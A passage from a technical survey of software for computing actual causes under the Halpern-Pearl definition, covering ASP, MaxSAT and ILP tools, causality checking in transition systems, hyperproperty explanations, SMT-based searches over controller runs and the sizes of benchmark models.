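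A complete list can be very long. It has 462 entries for the 11–0 election and would have about 2 × 10²⁹ for a 101–0 election. The tool therefore lets users limit how many causes it returns, but a user who sets a limit no longer knows whether the list is complete.

The contingency sets contain no unnecessary variables, but they aren't always the smallest possible. Suppose Billy throws two rocks, BH₁ and BH₂ record whether each one hits, BA records whether at least one does, and BS = SH ∨ BA. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, one can hold BA at 0 or hold both BH₁ and BH₂ at 0. Neither set contains the other, so the tool returns both. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2, based on the smaller set, but a user who stopped at the first answer might get the larger set and calculate 1/3.

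This example also contradicts the printed condition for checking, which requires exactly one preferred model that changes the whole candidate. Suzy's throw has two such models. In practice the tool requests one preferred model and compares its change facts with the candidate. One model is enough because every preferred model changes the whole candidate if the candidate is a cause.

When the user doesn't name a suspected cause, the tool treats every variable that affects the outcome as a candidate. "The bottle shattered" can then appear as its own cause, as it can in an unrestricted version of ILPwhy. Because the tool lists every cause, the user can skip that entry and still find Suzy's throw.

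### The 2025 measurements

Özcan and colleagues reused the 37 models from the 2020 test. On a laptop processor, they ran 187 inference queries and all 500 checking and finding queries in the benchmark's repository, 16 more than Ibrahim and Pretschner had reported.

| 500 checking and finding queries | ASP tool | MaxSAT | SAT with minimal contingency sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not answered | 0 | 1 | 22 |
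| Longest time | under 10 s | about 25 s | over 50 min |
| Peak memory | under 1 GB | 10 GB | 17 GB |

The ASP tool had more to compute than MaxSAT on these queries, since MaxSAT returns at most one cause and doesn't minimize the contingency set. The one query MaxSAT missed is weak evidence against the method. Özcan and colleagues attribute the miss to a ten-minute limit and expect that a little more time would have been enough, although elsewhere they give the limit for checking as two hours. The SAT method, HP2SAT's extension for smallest contingency sets, failed 22 times, mostly because it ran out of memory.

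Of the 500 candidates, 195 were single events and 421 had at most three variables. Inference is the harder test because it starts with far more possible causes. The ASP tool, like ILPwhy, answered all 187 inference queries. It was slightly slower than ILPwhy but listed every cause. The slowest query took 504 seconds, and no other took more than about 300. The ASP tool used at most 10 GB of memory, compared with 18 GB for ILPwhy.

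Özcan and colleagues ran the ASP tool once per query, but for the Java programs they did ten warm-up runs and averaged the next five. A single run doesn't show how much the time varies, and warm-up helps Java programs, which get faster as they run. The ASP tool still did better on checking, and a tenfold difference in memory is too large to be noise. The timing method might account for part of ILPwhy's small lead on inference.

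Some of the inferred causes had contingency sets of more than 600 variables. Every one of those variables is needed to show the dependence in that way, but a person can't examine an explanation that requires 600 other things to stay as they were. The 2025 results cover only time and memory. Özcan and colleagues plan a graphical interface and an evaluation with crime analysts who investigate serial sexual offending.

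### Equations with many inputs

The tool requires each equation to be written as a disjunction of conjunctions, such as (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C), and turns each conjunction into a rule. Any Boolean function can be written this way, but some need a great many rules. A majority vote among eleven people needs 462, one for each group of six.

*Parity* is worse. A parity function is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and circuits use it to detect transmission errors. Each conjunction has to include every input, because flipping an input that is missing from it would change the parity while the conjunction stayed true. Each conjunction therefore covers only one pattern of inputs. With 20 inputs, half of the 2²⁰ patterns have an odd number of 1s, so the equation needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rules.

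The usual way around this is to add helper variables. One helper records the parity of the first two inputs, the next combines that with the third input, and so on. Each helper takes two rules, as does the final output, so the 20-input equation needs 18 helpers and 38 rules. However, the solver may change or hold fixed any variable in a causal model, including a helper, and this can alter which events count as causes.

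The train from the first section shows how. Let A mean that the engineer sent the train to the right, B that the right-hand track was clear and C that the left-hand track was clear. The train arrives if Y = (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C), and all three inputs are 1. Now split the equation with two helpers, R = A ∧ B for "arrives by the right" and L = ¬A ∧ C for "arrives by the left", so that Y = R ∨ L:

| Intervention | R | L | Y |
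|---|---|---|---|
| none (what happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A ← 0, with L held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the single equation, sending the train to the right is only part of a cause of its arrival, together with the left-hand track being clear, because a train sent to the left would also have arrived. With the helpers, sending it to the right is a cause by itself, and the clear left-hand track is no longer part of any cause. Both models compute the same Y from the same A, B and C. Someone who split the equation only to satisfy the input format would have changed the causes without meaning to.

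For parity itself, the helpers are mostly safe. If a suspected event can change any of the inputs, one can hold all the inputs fixed except the first one it changes, and that single change flips the parity. A helper therefore cannot create a dependence that wasn't already there. This argument fails if the inputs also affect the outcome by another route, because holding them fixed might then block an effect that the suspected cause needs.

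One could avoid the problem by leaving out the choice rules for helpers, so that they always follow their definitions. SAT tools routinely add harmless helper variables of this kind when they convert a formula into clauses. Özcan and colleagues do not describe an option to leave out these rules. Without one, a user should add a helper only if it stands for something that could really have been held fixed.

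### Successors, and variables with more than two values

Many stories need variables with more than two values, such as one recording which of three candidates won an election. Özcan and colleagues sketch an extension in which a fact records each variable's actual value and a choice rule picks any other value. They expect trouble with large numerical ranges, because an ASP system first writes out every rule for every possible value. A sensor reading with a million possible values would produce at least a million rule copies.

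Eiter, Geibinger and Liu, in *Answer Set Programming for Actual Causality*, go further and report a working program for such models. The solver may set each variable to at most one value. If it picks the actual value, the variable is in the contingency set, and if it picks another, the variable is part of the cause. The program computes the actual and the counterfactual world side by side, whereas Özcan and colleagues generate a new program for every context and candidate. It also counts votes directly, so an election with eleven voters needs no list of 462 conjunctions. (The printed version misspells a name in the counterfactual half of the counting rule and would need correcting before use.)

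Eiter and colleagues object on practical grounds to the 2025 tool's dependence on asprin. They say that asprin's documentation ties it to an old version of the solver clingo, and that it has been less actively maintained since 2022. To keep causes minimal, their own program instructs the solver to try leaving each variable out of the cause first, so that the first model it finds contains no unnecessary part.

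They also argue that default negation is the wrong way to represent a value of 0. "Not sh" means that nothing shows Suzy's rock hit, whereas a 0 in a causal model means that it did not. They prefer *strong negation*, in which "Suzy's rock missed" is a fact that the program has to derive. For binary models without loops, both kinds of negation give the same verdict, since every variable that the program does not derive is 0. Their printed program still uses default negation to test negative conditions. The distinction matters more when variables can take several values, because "not red" does not specify which other colour the light showed.

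Eiter and colleagues ran the program on a computing cluster. It took at most 11.2 seconds to check candidates and at most 22.1 seconds to find one cause, and it used at most 732 MB of memory. These times are not comparable with the 504 seconds above, because the program stopped at one cause and did not minimize that cause's contingency set. Only 18 of the 693 test instances had variables with more than two values.

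They also show that deciding whether an outcome has any cause is NP-complete, and that computing one cause takes only logarithmically many calls to a solver for NP problems. With 8,000 variables, a binary search for the size of the smallest cause would take about 13 calls. Listing every cause has no comparable guarantee, as the elections show.

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents TrAC, an algorithm that lists every cause. The paper's theory covers variables with any finite number of values. TrAC works backward, starting with all the combinations of values in which the outcome does not occur and removing those that conflict with an equation. To test AC2 for a given cause and contingency set, it looks for a remaining combination that agrees with the context and with the actual values of the variables held fixed. The solver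 therefore never has to try alternative values one by one.

The table of combinations limits the method, because each additional binary variable doubles the table. On a machine with 32 GB of memory, TrAC finished all 390 random test models, which had 3 to 15 variables, but ran out of memory at 16 variables. All of these tests used binary variables, so there are no measurements yet for the more general theory. An earlier tool by Özcan and colleagues also lists all causes for binary models, and it handles far larger models than TrAC. Woydt and colleagues overlook this tool when they say that no earlier method was proven to list all causes.

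When a complete list is infeasible to compute, sampling is an alternative. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents approximate algorithms with adjustable precision. According to Woydt and colleagues, these algorithms test sampled alternative values by running the model forward, so they also work on models whose equations are hidden, but they may return answers that are not causes and may miss some causes.

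### Causes of database answers

Researchers had already used logic programs on a narrower problem, finding the causes of answers to database queries. Suppose a company's records contain four facts: Ann had a copy of a key, Ann logged in, Bob had a copy, and Bob logged in. The query "did anyone with a copy log in?" returns yes. A fact is a cause of this answer if we can delete some other facts with the answer still yes, and then change the answer to no by deleting that fact too. All four facts are causes. Ann's login, for example, is a cause because once Bob's login is deleted, deleting Ann's changes the answer to no.

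Leopoldo Bertossi computes such causes with *repair programs*. A repair deletes as little as possible from a database to make it satisfy a constraint. Here, the constraint would be that nobody with a copy logged in. For each person who had a copy and logged in, the program's main rule makes the solver delete one of those two facts. This produces four stable models, one for each way of picking a fact about Ann and a fact about Bob. A fact is a cause if at least one of these minimal deletions includes it. Each deletion removes two facts, so every fact has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

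A stable model of a repair program never contains an unnecessary deletion, so repair programs don't need a system like asprin to enforce minimality. Choice rules remove that guarantee because they let the solver include a fact that nothing requires, and the causal tool then has to restore minimality through preferences. As with Bertossi's diagnoses, no equation connects one stored fact with another, so each minimal deletion is a joint cause under the modified HP definition.

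Causes are easy to find for a fixed query without negation, because the number of matches grows only polynomially with the database. A fact is a cause if it belongs to a match that contains no smaller match. Negation makes the problem hard. *Causal Explanations for Stratified Datalog* (2026) studies a query language that allows negation as long as no relation depends on its own negation. In this language, a missing fact can cause a negative answer, and deciding whether a given missing fact is a cause is NP-complete even for a single fixed query. The hardness proof, like Halpern's for causal models, makes one fact a cause exactly when a given Boolean formula can be made true.

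### Causes defined by proofs

ASP does not require a counterfactual definition of cause. In *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality*, Gelfond, Fandinno and Balai (2023) define a cause through the derivation of what happened, without testing what would have happened otherwise.

Gelfond and colleagues begin by criticizing models such as the one for the rock-throwing story, where the equation BH = BT ∧ ¬SH has Suzy's rock arriving first built into it. If Billy's rock had arrived first, the equations would have to be rewritten, even though rocks and bottles would behave as before. Gelfond and colleagues therefore separate general laws from the record of a particular case. Under one law, a thrown rock breaks an unbroken bottle when it arrives. The record includes who threw and the fact that Suzy's throwing time plus her rock's flight time is less than the same sum for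 Billy. Reversing that inequality gives the story in which Billy's rock arrives first.

The method takes the proofs that the change occurred and discards any that use more causal laws than another proof needs. It then looks for the moment from which the actions taken so far are enough to derive the change. The deliberate actions that start such a proof at that moment are the cause. In the rock-throwing story, the only proof runs from Suzy's throw to the broken bottle, so her throw is the cause.

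The two approaches disagree on several variations:

| Story | Gelfond and colleagues | Modified HP definition |
|---|---|---|
| Both rocks arrive together | each throw is a cause | the two throws form one joint cause |
| Suzy throws because someone ordered her to | only the order is a cause | the order and the throw are each causes |
| Suzy can hit only if she aims first | only the throw is a cause | aiming and throwing are each causes |
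| The engineer switches the train's track | the switch is not a cause | depends on the choice of variables |

Aiming isn't counted as a cause in the third story because, at the time, nobody could have derived that the bottle would break. Someone assigning blame might welcome that result, but the same rule would clear a mechanic who disabled the brakes before anyone had decided to drive the car, if the driver's later decision made the crash derivable. The proof-based definition is more consistent in the train story, where it gives the same result whether the engineer acts before or after the train reaches the fork.

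None of this work has measurements like those for the HP tools. Gelfond and colleagues leave algorithms and an implementation to future work. They suggest that xclingo, an existing program that explains why a stable model contains a given fact, could provide the first step.

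## Model checkers and SMT solvers: causes in systems that run over time

In the rock-throwing and election models, each event happens at most once. A railway crossing or an autopilot keeps running, so the same event can happen many times, and the order of two events can decide whether there is an accident. Baier and colleagues report that some verification researchers reject the HP definition as a starting point because it is propositional, meaning it deals only with fixed statements that are true or false. Others have kept the definition's outline but changed its conditions to suit running systems.

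### Unrolling a system

To describe a running system with structural equations, one can *unroll* it, which means giving every variable a separate copy for each time step. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, use the example of a car that starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the mountain to its right. Its position and velocity follow the equations

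pos(t+1) = pos(t) + vel(t)
vel(t+1) = vel(t) + 0.001 · action(t) − g · cos(3 · pos(t))

where g is the strength of gravity and action(t) is −1 if the controller accelerates to the left, 1 if it accelerates to the right and 0 if it does neither. Position affects velocity and velocity affects position, but each copy depends only on copies from the step before, so the unrolled model has no loops. It is much larger, though. The car has 100 steps to reach the flag, which turns three variables into about 300. (IBM's grid of signals and cycles is also an unrolled model, but without the equations that connect one cycle to the next.)

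Time-stamped copies also make small delays look important. If a train arrives at step 6 instead of step 5, "the train arrives at step 5" becomes false and "the train arrives at step 6" becomes true, even if the delay had nothing to do with the accident. Structural equations give only one result for each context, but at a real crossing either the car or the train might move next, so the modeler has to add an outside variable for every such choice.

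Verification tools usually work with a *transition system*, a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an event. A *run* is a path along the arrows from a starting state, and several arrows may leave the same state. An *explicit-state* model checker visits the states one by one. *Bounded model checking* instead describes runs of k steps with a single Boolean formula, which requires the first state to be a starting state, each later state to follow from the one before, and the run to violate the specification. A SAT solver either finds such a run or proves that none exists, in which case the model checker increases k and tries again.

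SAT solvers handle only true and false, so using one on the car's equations requires encoding every number as bits. A solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) extends SAT with arithmetic and accepts such equations directly.

### Causality checking: good runs against bad runs

Leitner-Fischer and Leue (2012), in *Causality Checking for Complex System Models*, look for causes by comparing the runs of a transition system with each other. Their example is a railway crossing, where a train and a car can each approach, enter and leave, and a gate can close, open or fail. A run is bad if the car and the train are ever on the crossing together. For example, this run is bad:

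train approaches, car approaches, gate fails, car enters, train enters

If the car leaves before the train enters, the run is good.

The method adapts the HP conditions as follows:

- **AC1.** Some run contains the suspected events and is bad.
- **AC2, first part.** Some run with different events, or a different order, is good.
- **AC2, second part.** When the suspected events happen in the given order, no additional events prevent the accident.
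- **AC3.** No smaller collection of events meets these conditions.
- **OC1.** This new condition tests whether the order of the events matters.

The program SpinCause checks the conditions by comparing sets of events. It keeps a bad run as a candidate if no shorter bad run consists of a subset of its events. It then looks for good runs that contain all of the candidate's events in the same order, plus at least one more. In the example, the additional event is the car leaving, so the candidate fails the second part of AC2. SpinCause keeps the candidate and adds to the cause the condition that the car does *not* leave between entering and the train's arrival on the crossing.

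To test order, the program compares bad runs that contain the same events. The accident happens whether the train or the car approaches first, so that order isn't part of the cause, but the car has to approach before it enters. The model has 133 states and 47 bad runs, and the program reduces those runs to two causes. In one, the gate fails and the car is still on the crossing when the train enters. In the other, the gate works but closes when the car is already on the crossing, and the train then enters.

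The first part of AC2 rules out almost nothing here. Stopping a bad run just before the accident gives a good run, so every bad run satisfies this condition. Minimality determines the causes, which makes them closer to the minimal cut sets of a fault tree than to HP causes. The method also has no contingency set, because it only considers runs that the system can actually produce.

The HP definition starts from what happened on one occasion, whereas causality checking with SpinCause lists every way the model allows the accident to happen. Baier and colleagues call the first notion of cause backward-looking and the second forward-looking, and note that forward-looking notions suit the design stage. The Konstanz group uses SpinCause at that stage, as part of QuantUM, a tool that reads engineers' design models and presents the causes as fault trees.

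To explain a particular accident, we would have to check which of the listed causes fits it. If we write the rock-throwing story as a transition system with separate events for throws and hits, the method would list two causes, Suzy's throw followed by her hit and Billy's throw followed by his. Only Suzy's fits what happened, so the method handles this case of preemption correctly. If the model contained only the throws, both causes would fit.

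Repeated events cause more trouble. The method numbers them, so the first and second trains to approach count as different events. Leitner-Fischer and Leue describe a run in which one train passes safely and the gate reopens. A second train then approaches, the gate fails, and the car and that train enter the crossing together. SpinCause discards this run as non-minimal because a bad run with only one train is shorter. But the comparison ignores order, so it matches the train in the shorter run with the first train in the longer one, which passed safely. If one takes the numbering literally, the reported causes describe accidents with the first train, so they don't fit this accident with the second.

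### Using a SAT solver to find only new runs

SpinCause has to store a very large number of runs. It also has to switch off a standard optimization that skips equivalent orders of events, because testing OC1 requires those orders. Leitner-Fischer and Leue argue that their algorithm takes polynomial time, but this can only be true if time is measured against the number of runs, which was about 15 million for one model of an airport radar.

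In 2015, Beer, Heidinger and colleagues, in *Symbolic Causality Checking Using Bounded Model Checking*, replaced the stored runs with a series of questions to a SAT solver. (Adrian Beer of Konstanz is not the Beer who worked on IBM's red dots.) For each length k, up to a limit, the program does the following:

1. The solver looks for a bad run of length k.
2. The program records which events happened and, for each pair, which came first. If it already knows a bad run with the same events, it merges the two records.
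3. It adds a constraint that excludes every run that fits the causes found so far, and the solver looks again.
4. When there are no new bad runs, the solver looks for good runs that fit the known causes. The program treats the additional events in such a run as preventing the accident and adds their absence to the cause.

For the radar model with 15 million runs, this took 32 iterations. Step 3 keeps this number low because one constraint can exclude a huge number of runs that differ only in irrelevant ways.

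However, recording order by pairs can exclude too much. Suppose the solver finds one bad run in which the gate fails before the car approaches and another in which it fails after the car has entered. The program then treats the timing of the gate failure as irrelevant. It therefore also accepts a failure between the car's approach and its entry, and excludes that order from the search for bad runs without testing it.

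The length limit can also make the program omit part of a cause. A good run that contains all the events of a bad run and one more is longer than the bad run, so it may exceed the limit when the bad run does not. With a limit of five steps, the program would find a five-step accident but not the six-step run in which the car leaves in time, so it would omit "the car does not leave" from the cause.

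Beer and colleagues compared the two versions on six models, with a limit of 20 steps:

| Model | States | Explicit-state search | Bounded model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway crossing | 133 | 0.7 s, 18 MB | 17 s, 122 MB |
| Airbag controller | 155,464 | 1.6 s, 19 MB | 35 s, 192 MB |
| Airport radar, one channel | 1 million | 9 s, 51 MB | 51 s, 303 MB |
| Airport radar, second channel as an error counter | 46 million | 91 s, 827 MB | 186 s, 301 MB |
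| Car control unit | 75 million | 238 s, 10,900 MB | 63 s, 184 MB |
| Airport radar, two full channels | 1 trillion | out of memory | 2,925 s, 1,452 MB |

The explicit-state search was faster on the four smallest models, but it used eight processor cores while bounded model checking used one. The paper says bounded model checking was also faster on the radar with an error counter, but in the paper's own measurements, bounded model checking took twice as long.

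The result for the car control unit is hard to use because the new program couldn't yet tell repeated events apart and gave wrong causes when events repeated. Beer and colleagues acknowledge this and say it affects only the car control unit, though the run with two trains suggests that events can repeat in the railway model as well. They believe the error has no significant effect on the memory measurements, which were their main concern.

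The best evidence for the SAT version is therefore the radar with two full channels. Copying the channel squares the number of states, from a million to a trillion. The explicit-state search ran out of memory on a computer with 144 GB, while bounded model checking finished in 49 minutes and used 1.5 GB.

Both programs handle only specifications that a finite run can violate, such as "the car and the train are never on the crossing together". *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) extends the approach to specifications that require something to happen eventually, such as a lift arriving after someone calls it. *(De-)Composing Causality in Labeled Transition Systems* (2016) makes prevention a separate condition, AC2(c), which requires that inserting the preventing events always removes the effect.

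### When the counterexample is a set of runs

Some specifications, called *hyperproperties*, compare runs with each other. For example, a security rule might require that a device's public outputs never depend on its secret inputs. Showing a violation takes two runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs. In *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, Coenen and colleagues (2022) adapt the modified HP definition to hyperproperties.

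Their example is a device with no public input. Its public output at steps 1 and 2 follows the equations

out₁ = ¬secret₀
out₂ = ¬secret₁ ∨ ¬out₁

The model checker returns the two runs in the first two rows of this table:

| Run | secret₀ | secret₁ | out₁ | out₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second run with secret₀ ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second run with secret₀ ← 0 and out₂ held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

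The runs violate the rule because they differ in out₁. Removing the first secret input from the second run corrects out₁, but the second secret input then takes effect and changes out₂. This is preemption, since the second input made no difference in the actual run. Because out₂ was actually 1, it may go into the contingency set. The two runs then agree, so the first secret input is a cause by itself. Without a contingency set, one would have to blame both inputs. (The *absence* of a secret input at the start of the first run is another cause, because adding one there makes the first run match the second.)

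The definition keeps all three conditions of the modified HP definition, but only inputs can be causes and only outputs can be held fixed. After each intervention, the system's transitions determine the outputs, so the explanation can include a secret input that does not appear in the specification. HyperVis, an earlier tool that uses only the runs and the formula, highlighted the differing outputs in this example but missed the secret input that caused the difference. IBM's red dots would have the same limitation.

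Coenen and colleagues apply contingencies by chaining together one copy of the system for each step of the counterexample. Extra switches can reset any output to its value in the counterexample, and the system continues from the resulting state. The chain can represent every contingency only if the system has a separate state for every combination of outputs. Otherwise, the causes may be less precise.

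The program first makes a list of inputs that might belong to a cause. For each transition in the counterexample, it uses a SAT solver to find which inputs forced it, and it adds any inputs that directly affect whether the formula holds. It then tests subsets of the list, smallest first. For each subset, it flips all the inputs in it and, if the violation remains, looks for a contingency set.

Coenen and colleagues claim that every cause is contained in the list, but they overlook overdetermination. Suppose an input at step 0 or step 1 switches on a light, which then stays on. The specification requires the light to be off at step 2, and the input arrives at both steps. The cause is the two inputs together. The light is already on by step 1, so the second input doesn't force any transition, and the list can leave it out. The algorithm as published would then return the first input alone,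 even though the light would still be on without it.

The program took 55 milliseconds to 1.5 seconds to find all the causes it could on six examples, including a pair of drones and a circuit that shares access between users. The examples were small, and most didn't need a contingency set. Searching for a contingency set takes exponential time in the size of the system in the worst case. The program can handle only rules about *all* combinations of runs, not rules that require some matching run to exist.

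The last row of the table is impossible because the device's equations give out₂ = 0 for those inputs. In *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023) avoid this problem by considering only runs the system can produce. They count passing through a set of states C as a cause of reaching E if, among the runs that avoid C, those most similar to the actual run also avoid E.

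For example, a driver heads north on a highway, takes the second of three exits, drives straight east through a town and gets stuck in a jam on an access road. The distance between two runs is the number of steps at which their directions differ. The closest runs that avoid the second exit take the first or third, and both lead to access roads without a jam. Taking the second exit was therefore a cause of getting stuck, even though the driver could have reached the same jam from another exit by turning in the town.

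Parreaux and colleagues show that one can check such causes in polynomial time for three common distance measures. They also show that, with the measure used here, their causes are consistent with HP but-for causes. Replacing AC2 with a comparison of nearby runs makes checking faster but removes the contingency set. In the rock-throwing story, Billy's rock would normally break the bottle in the closest run in which Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw would not count as a cause.

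Later work on counterexamples addresses specifications with deadlines. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) deals with a temporal logic that can express requirements such as a response arriving within five seconds.

### Searching a coarse model first

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour look for the decisions that led controllers to fail, including controllers trained by machine learning. Their program takes a collection of runs, some successful and some not, and uses the SMT solver Z3 to find a cause that meets three conditions:

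- **AC1.** In some run, the cause occurs and the failure follows.
- **AC2(a).** In some other run, neither the cause nor the failure ever occurs.
- **AC2(b).** Consider every run that matches the failing run on the variables along the causal path and differs from it on the remaining variables. If the cause occurs in such a run, the failure follows.

These conditions follow the older HP definitions, including their second clause, but replace interventions with comparisons between runs. The method omits AC3, so a cause may contain unnecessary parts.

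In one run of the car example, the car first accelerates to the right and never reaches the flag. In another, it starts from the same position at the same speed but accelerates to the left, gains momentum and reaches the flag. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that the first acceleration to the right was the actual cause of the failure.

The conditions don't justify that conclusion. The successful run also accelerates to the left at the next step, and AC2(a) doesn't require the two runs to be alike in any respect. AC2(b) holds automatically in this example, because every variable under consideration lies on the causal path and there are no others on which a run could differ. As printed, the conditions would accept any event that precedes the failure in one run and never occurs in some successful run. The version of the program that searches the data directly is stricter, because it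 looks for runs that share the failing run's features except for the suspected decision.

The number of runs makes a direct search slow, so the program starts with simplified versions of the collection. AC1 and AC2(a) each require only one suitable run, so the program looks for such runs in a small sample. Any run it finds there is also in the full collection. If either condition lacks a suitable run, the program enlarges the sample.

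AC2(b) is a claim about *every* run of a certain kind. To check it, the program merges states that are close together into a smaller model that allows every run the original allows, and possibly more. If the condition holds in the merged model, it therefore also holds in the original. If it fails, the run that violates it may be *spurious*, meaning that it exists only because of the merging. If it is, the program removes the states responsible and tries again. The program must not merge states that lead to different outcomes along the causal path, since that could hide the difference between a successful decision and a failed one.

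Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour prove that any cause the program returns also meets the three conditions in the original collection, but the program may miss causes or never finish. The proof covers only the runs supplied, so one more run could show that AC2(b) is false.

They tested the method on three simulated systems:

| Simulation | Controller | Successful runs | Example of a reported cause |
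|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 47 neural networks | 17% | accelerating to the right at the start |
| Lunar lander | over 570 neural networks trained by reinforcement learning | 11% | firing the main engine instead of the left one |
| F-16 climbing to a set altitude | conventional autopilot | 21% | opening the throttle too far at the start |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | conventional autopilot | 33% | none described |

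For the lunar lander, the program handled 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. Without the simplified models, Z3 exceeded the 20-minute limit at 20,000 runs, and a direct search with ordinary data-analysis software exceeded it at 55,000. That software was also faster than Z3 when both used the simplified models. The task was mostly to look up matching runs among existing ones, so Z3's ability to reason about arithmetic added little.

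The size of the first sample also affected the running time. With 1,000 runs of the car, starting from 1% of them took 28 rounds of enlargement and about a second, while starting from 10% took two rounds and a tenth of a second. A larger sample takes longer to search, but 10% was the fastest of the three sizes tested for both the car and the lander.

The lander is a better comparison than the car. Two controllers had drifted to the same point left of the landing pad. One fired its left engine, moved right and landed on the pad, while the other fired its main engine and missed. The F-16 runs also began at the same altitude and speed, but one autopilot opened the throttle to 0.64 and the other left it at 0. The first autopilot then applied full throttle, raised the nose sharply, overcorrected and exceeded a safety limit on the angle between the wing and the airflow. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour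 regard the successful run as sufficient evidence that the initial decision caused the failure.

In both cases, the runs continued to differ after the decision in question. The second autopilot also used the elevators more gently at the next step, which may have kept it within the limit. Since all of these systems are simulations, one could restart the failed run, change only the initial throttle setting and let the same controller fly on. That would be an intervention in the HP sense, and it would show whether the first decision was a but-for cause.

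Even that test is harder to apply when chance is involved, because the same decision may succeed in one simulation and fail in the next. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour leave probabilistic causes and partly observable systems to future work. According to Baier and colleagues, philosophers widely agree that a cause should make its effect more likely, but simple comparisons of probabilities can mislead when other events influence both the supposed cause and the effect. For instance, some of the lander's controllers overuse the right engine in a strong wind. If the wind also makes the lander more likely to miss the pad, heavy use of that engine will tend to accompany failure even in runs where it did no harm.

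## How large a causal model the tools handle

The largest causal model in the published tests of the HP definition has 8,207 variables. The table compares this with the largest tests of the other tools. It also gives the longest time and peak memory that Özcan and colleagues measured on one laptop in 2025 for the MaxSAT check, ILPwhy and the ASP tool.

| Tool | Definition | Kind of model | Task | Largest test completed | Time and memory | Computer |
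|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red dots in RuleBase PE | 2001 HP, adapted | signal trace, no equations between signals | marking causes, approximately | 5,000 cycles | 20 s | – |
| HP2SAT (2019 test) | modified HP | binary, no loops | checking | 4,103 variables | under 8 s | 8 GB |
| MaxSAT check | modified HP | binary, no loops | checking, finding one cause | 8,207 variables | 25 s, 10 GB | 32 GB |
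| ILPwhy | modified HP | binary, no loops | inferring one cause | 8,207 variables | under 10 min, 18 GB | 32 GB |
| ASP tool, given a candidate | modified HP | binary, no loops | checking, finding all causes | 8,207 variables | under 10 s, under 1 GB | 32 GB |
| ASP tool, no candidate | modified HP | binary, no loops | inferring all causes | 8,207 variables | 504 s, 10 GB | 32 GB |
| Backward search in *Searching for Actual Causes* | modified HP | finitely many values, no loops | inferring all causes | 113 variables | about 1 s | – |
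| TrAC | modified HP | finitely many values, no loops | inferring all causes | 15 variables | – | 32 GB |
| Causality checking with bounded model checking | HP, adapted | transition system | listing the ways an accident can happen | 1 trillion states | 49 min, 1.5 GB | 144 GB |
| SMT search on simplified models | older HP, adapted, without AC3 | recorded runs | inferring a cause | 80,000 runs | under 250 s | – |

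The sizes in the table count different things. The trace with 5,000 cycles has two signals, so it contains 10,000 binary values, more than any causal model in the table, but no equation connects one value with another. A system with a trillion states can be smaller than a model with 8,207 variables, because a state is one combination of values for the whole system, and 40 binary variables already have about a trillion combinations. Unrolling 40 variables over the 20 steps that the search allowed would give 800 variables. The 80,000 runs of the lunar lander add evidence about the same few quantities but do not make the model larger.

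### What is in the benchmark

The figure of about 8,000 variables comes from a collection of 37 models that Ibrahim and Pretschner assembled in 2020 because no standard test set existed. Özcan and colleagues reused the collection in 2025.

| Models | Number | Variables in each |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the literature | 9 | 5 for rock throwing |
| Leak in an undersea oil and gas system | 2 | 41 |
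| Mid-air collision over Überlingen, 2002 | 1 | 95 |
| Theft of a master key, original versions | 2 | 36 and 91 |
| Small binary trees | 7 | at most 400 |
| Theft of a master key, enlarged versions | 12 | 550 to 7,150 |
| Large binary trees, alone or joined to random models | 4 | 2,047 to 8,207 |

The first five rows contain the 21 models with at most 400 variables. Every larger model is either an enlarged version of the theft model or artificially generated. The largest model of a real accident has 95 variables, and the queries about it took under a second even with HP2SAT, so speed is not a reason to prefer one tool to another for a model of that size.

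Ibrahim and Pretschner included larger models because they expect programs to generate causal models, for instance from the architecture of a computer system. That forecast is reasonable, but the benchmark doesn't test it. The theft model grows by repeating the same 11 variables for each new suspect, whereas a generated model of a large software system would contain many different kinds of component.

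### How many of the variables matter

*Searching for Actual Causes* prints the equations of the theft model, which make it possible to work out how hard its questions are. A thief can get the master key in two ways, by decrypting it or by stealing a copy that is already decrypted. Let DKᵢ mean that suspect i decrypts the key, GPᵢ that he gets the passphrase and GKᵢ that he gets the encrypted key. Then

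DKᵢ = GPᵢ ∧ GKᵢ ∧ ¬DK₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬DKᵢ₋₁

so a suspect decrypts the key only if nobody earlier in the list has done so. Equations of the same form cover the theft of a decrypted copy. The model is thus the rock-throwing story with a longer queue of throwers, in which the first success preempts all later ones.

The largest version has about 650 suspects. Suppose an investigator asks whether the key was lost because the first suspect found the passphrase in a script. His discovery can affect whether he gets the passphrase, whether each of the 650 suspects decrypts the key, whether anyone does, and whether the key is lost. Including the discovery itself, that makes 654 variables. The discovery cannot affect the loss through the other 6,500 or so variables, so the ASP tool drops them. This helps explain why Özcan and colleagues saw some of the largest questions shrink to roughly 700 variables.

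If the investigator asks the same question about the last suspect, only five variables remain, because nobody comes after him in the list. The number of relevant variables in the same model can therefore be 654 or five, depending on the question.

The equations also suggest where the contingency sets of more than 600 variables came from. Suppose all 650 suspects were ready to decrypt the key and the first one did. Undoing his success lets the second suspect succeed, holding the second's failure fixed lets the third succeed, and so on. Showing that the first suspect was a cause therefore requires holding all 649 other failures fixed.

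The size of the candidate cause also matters, especially in inference, where any variable that affects the outcome could be part of a cause. In the theft model, every variable affects the loss, so the ASP tool cannot drop any when it infers the causes. This helps explain why its slowest inference took so much longer than its slowest check.

### Models of equal size with different equations

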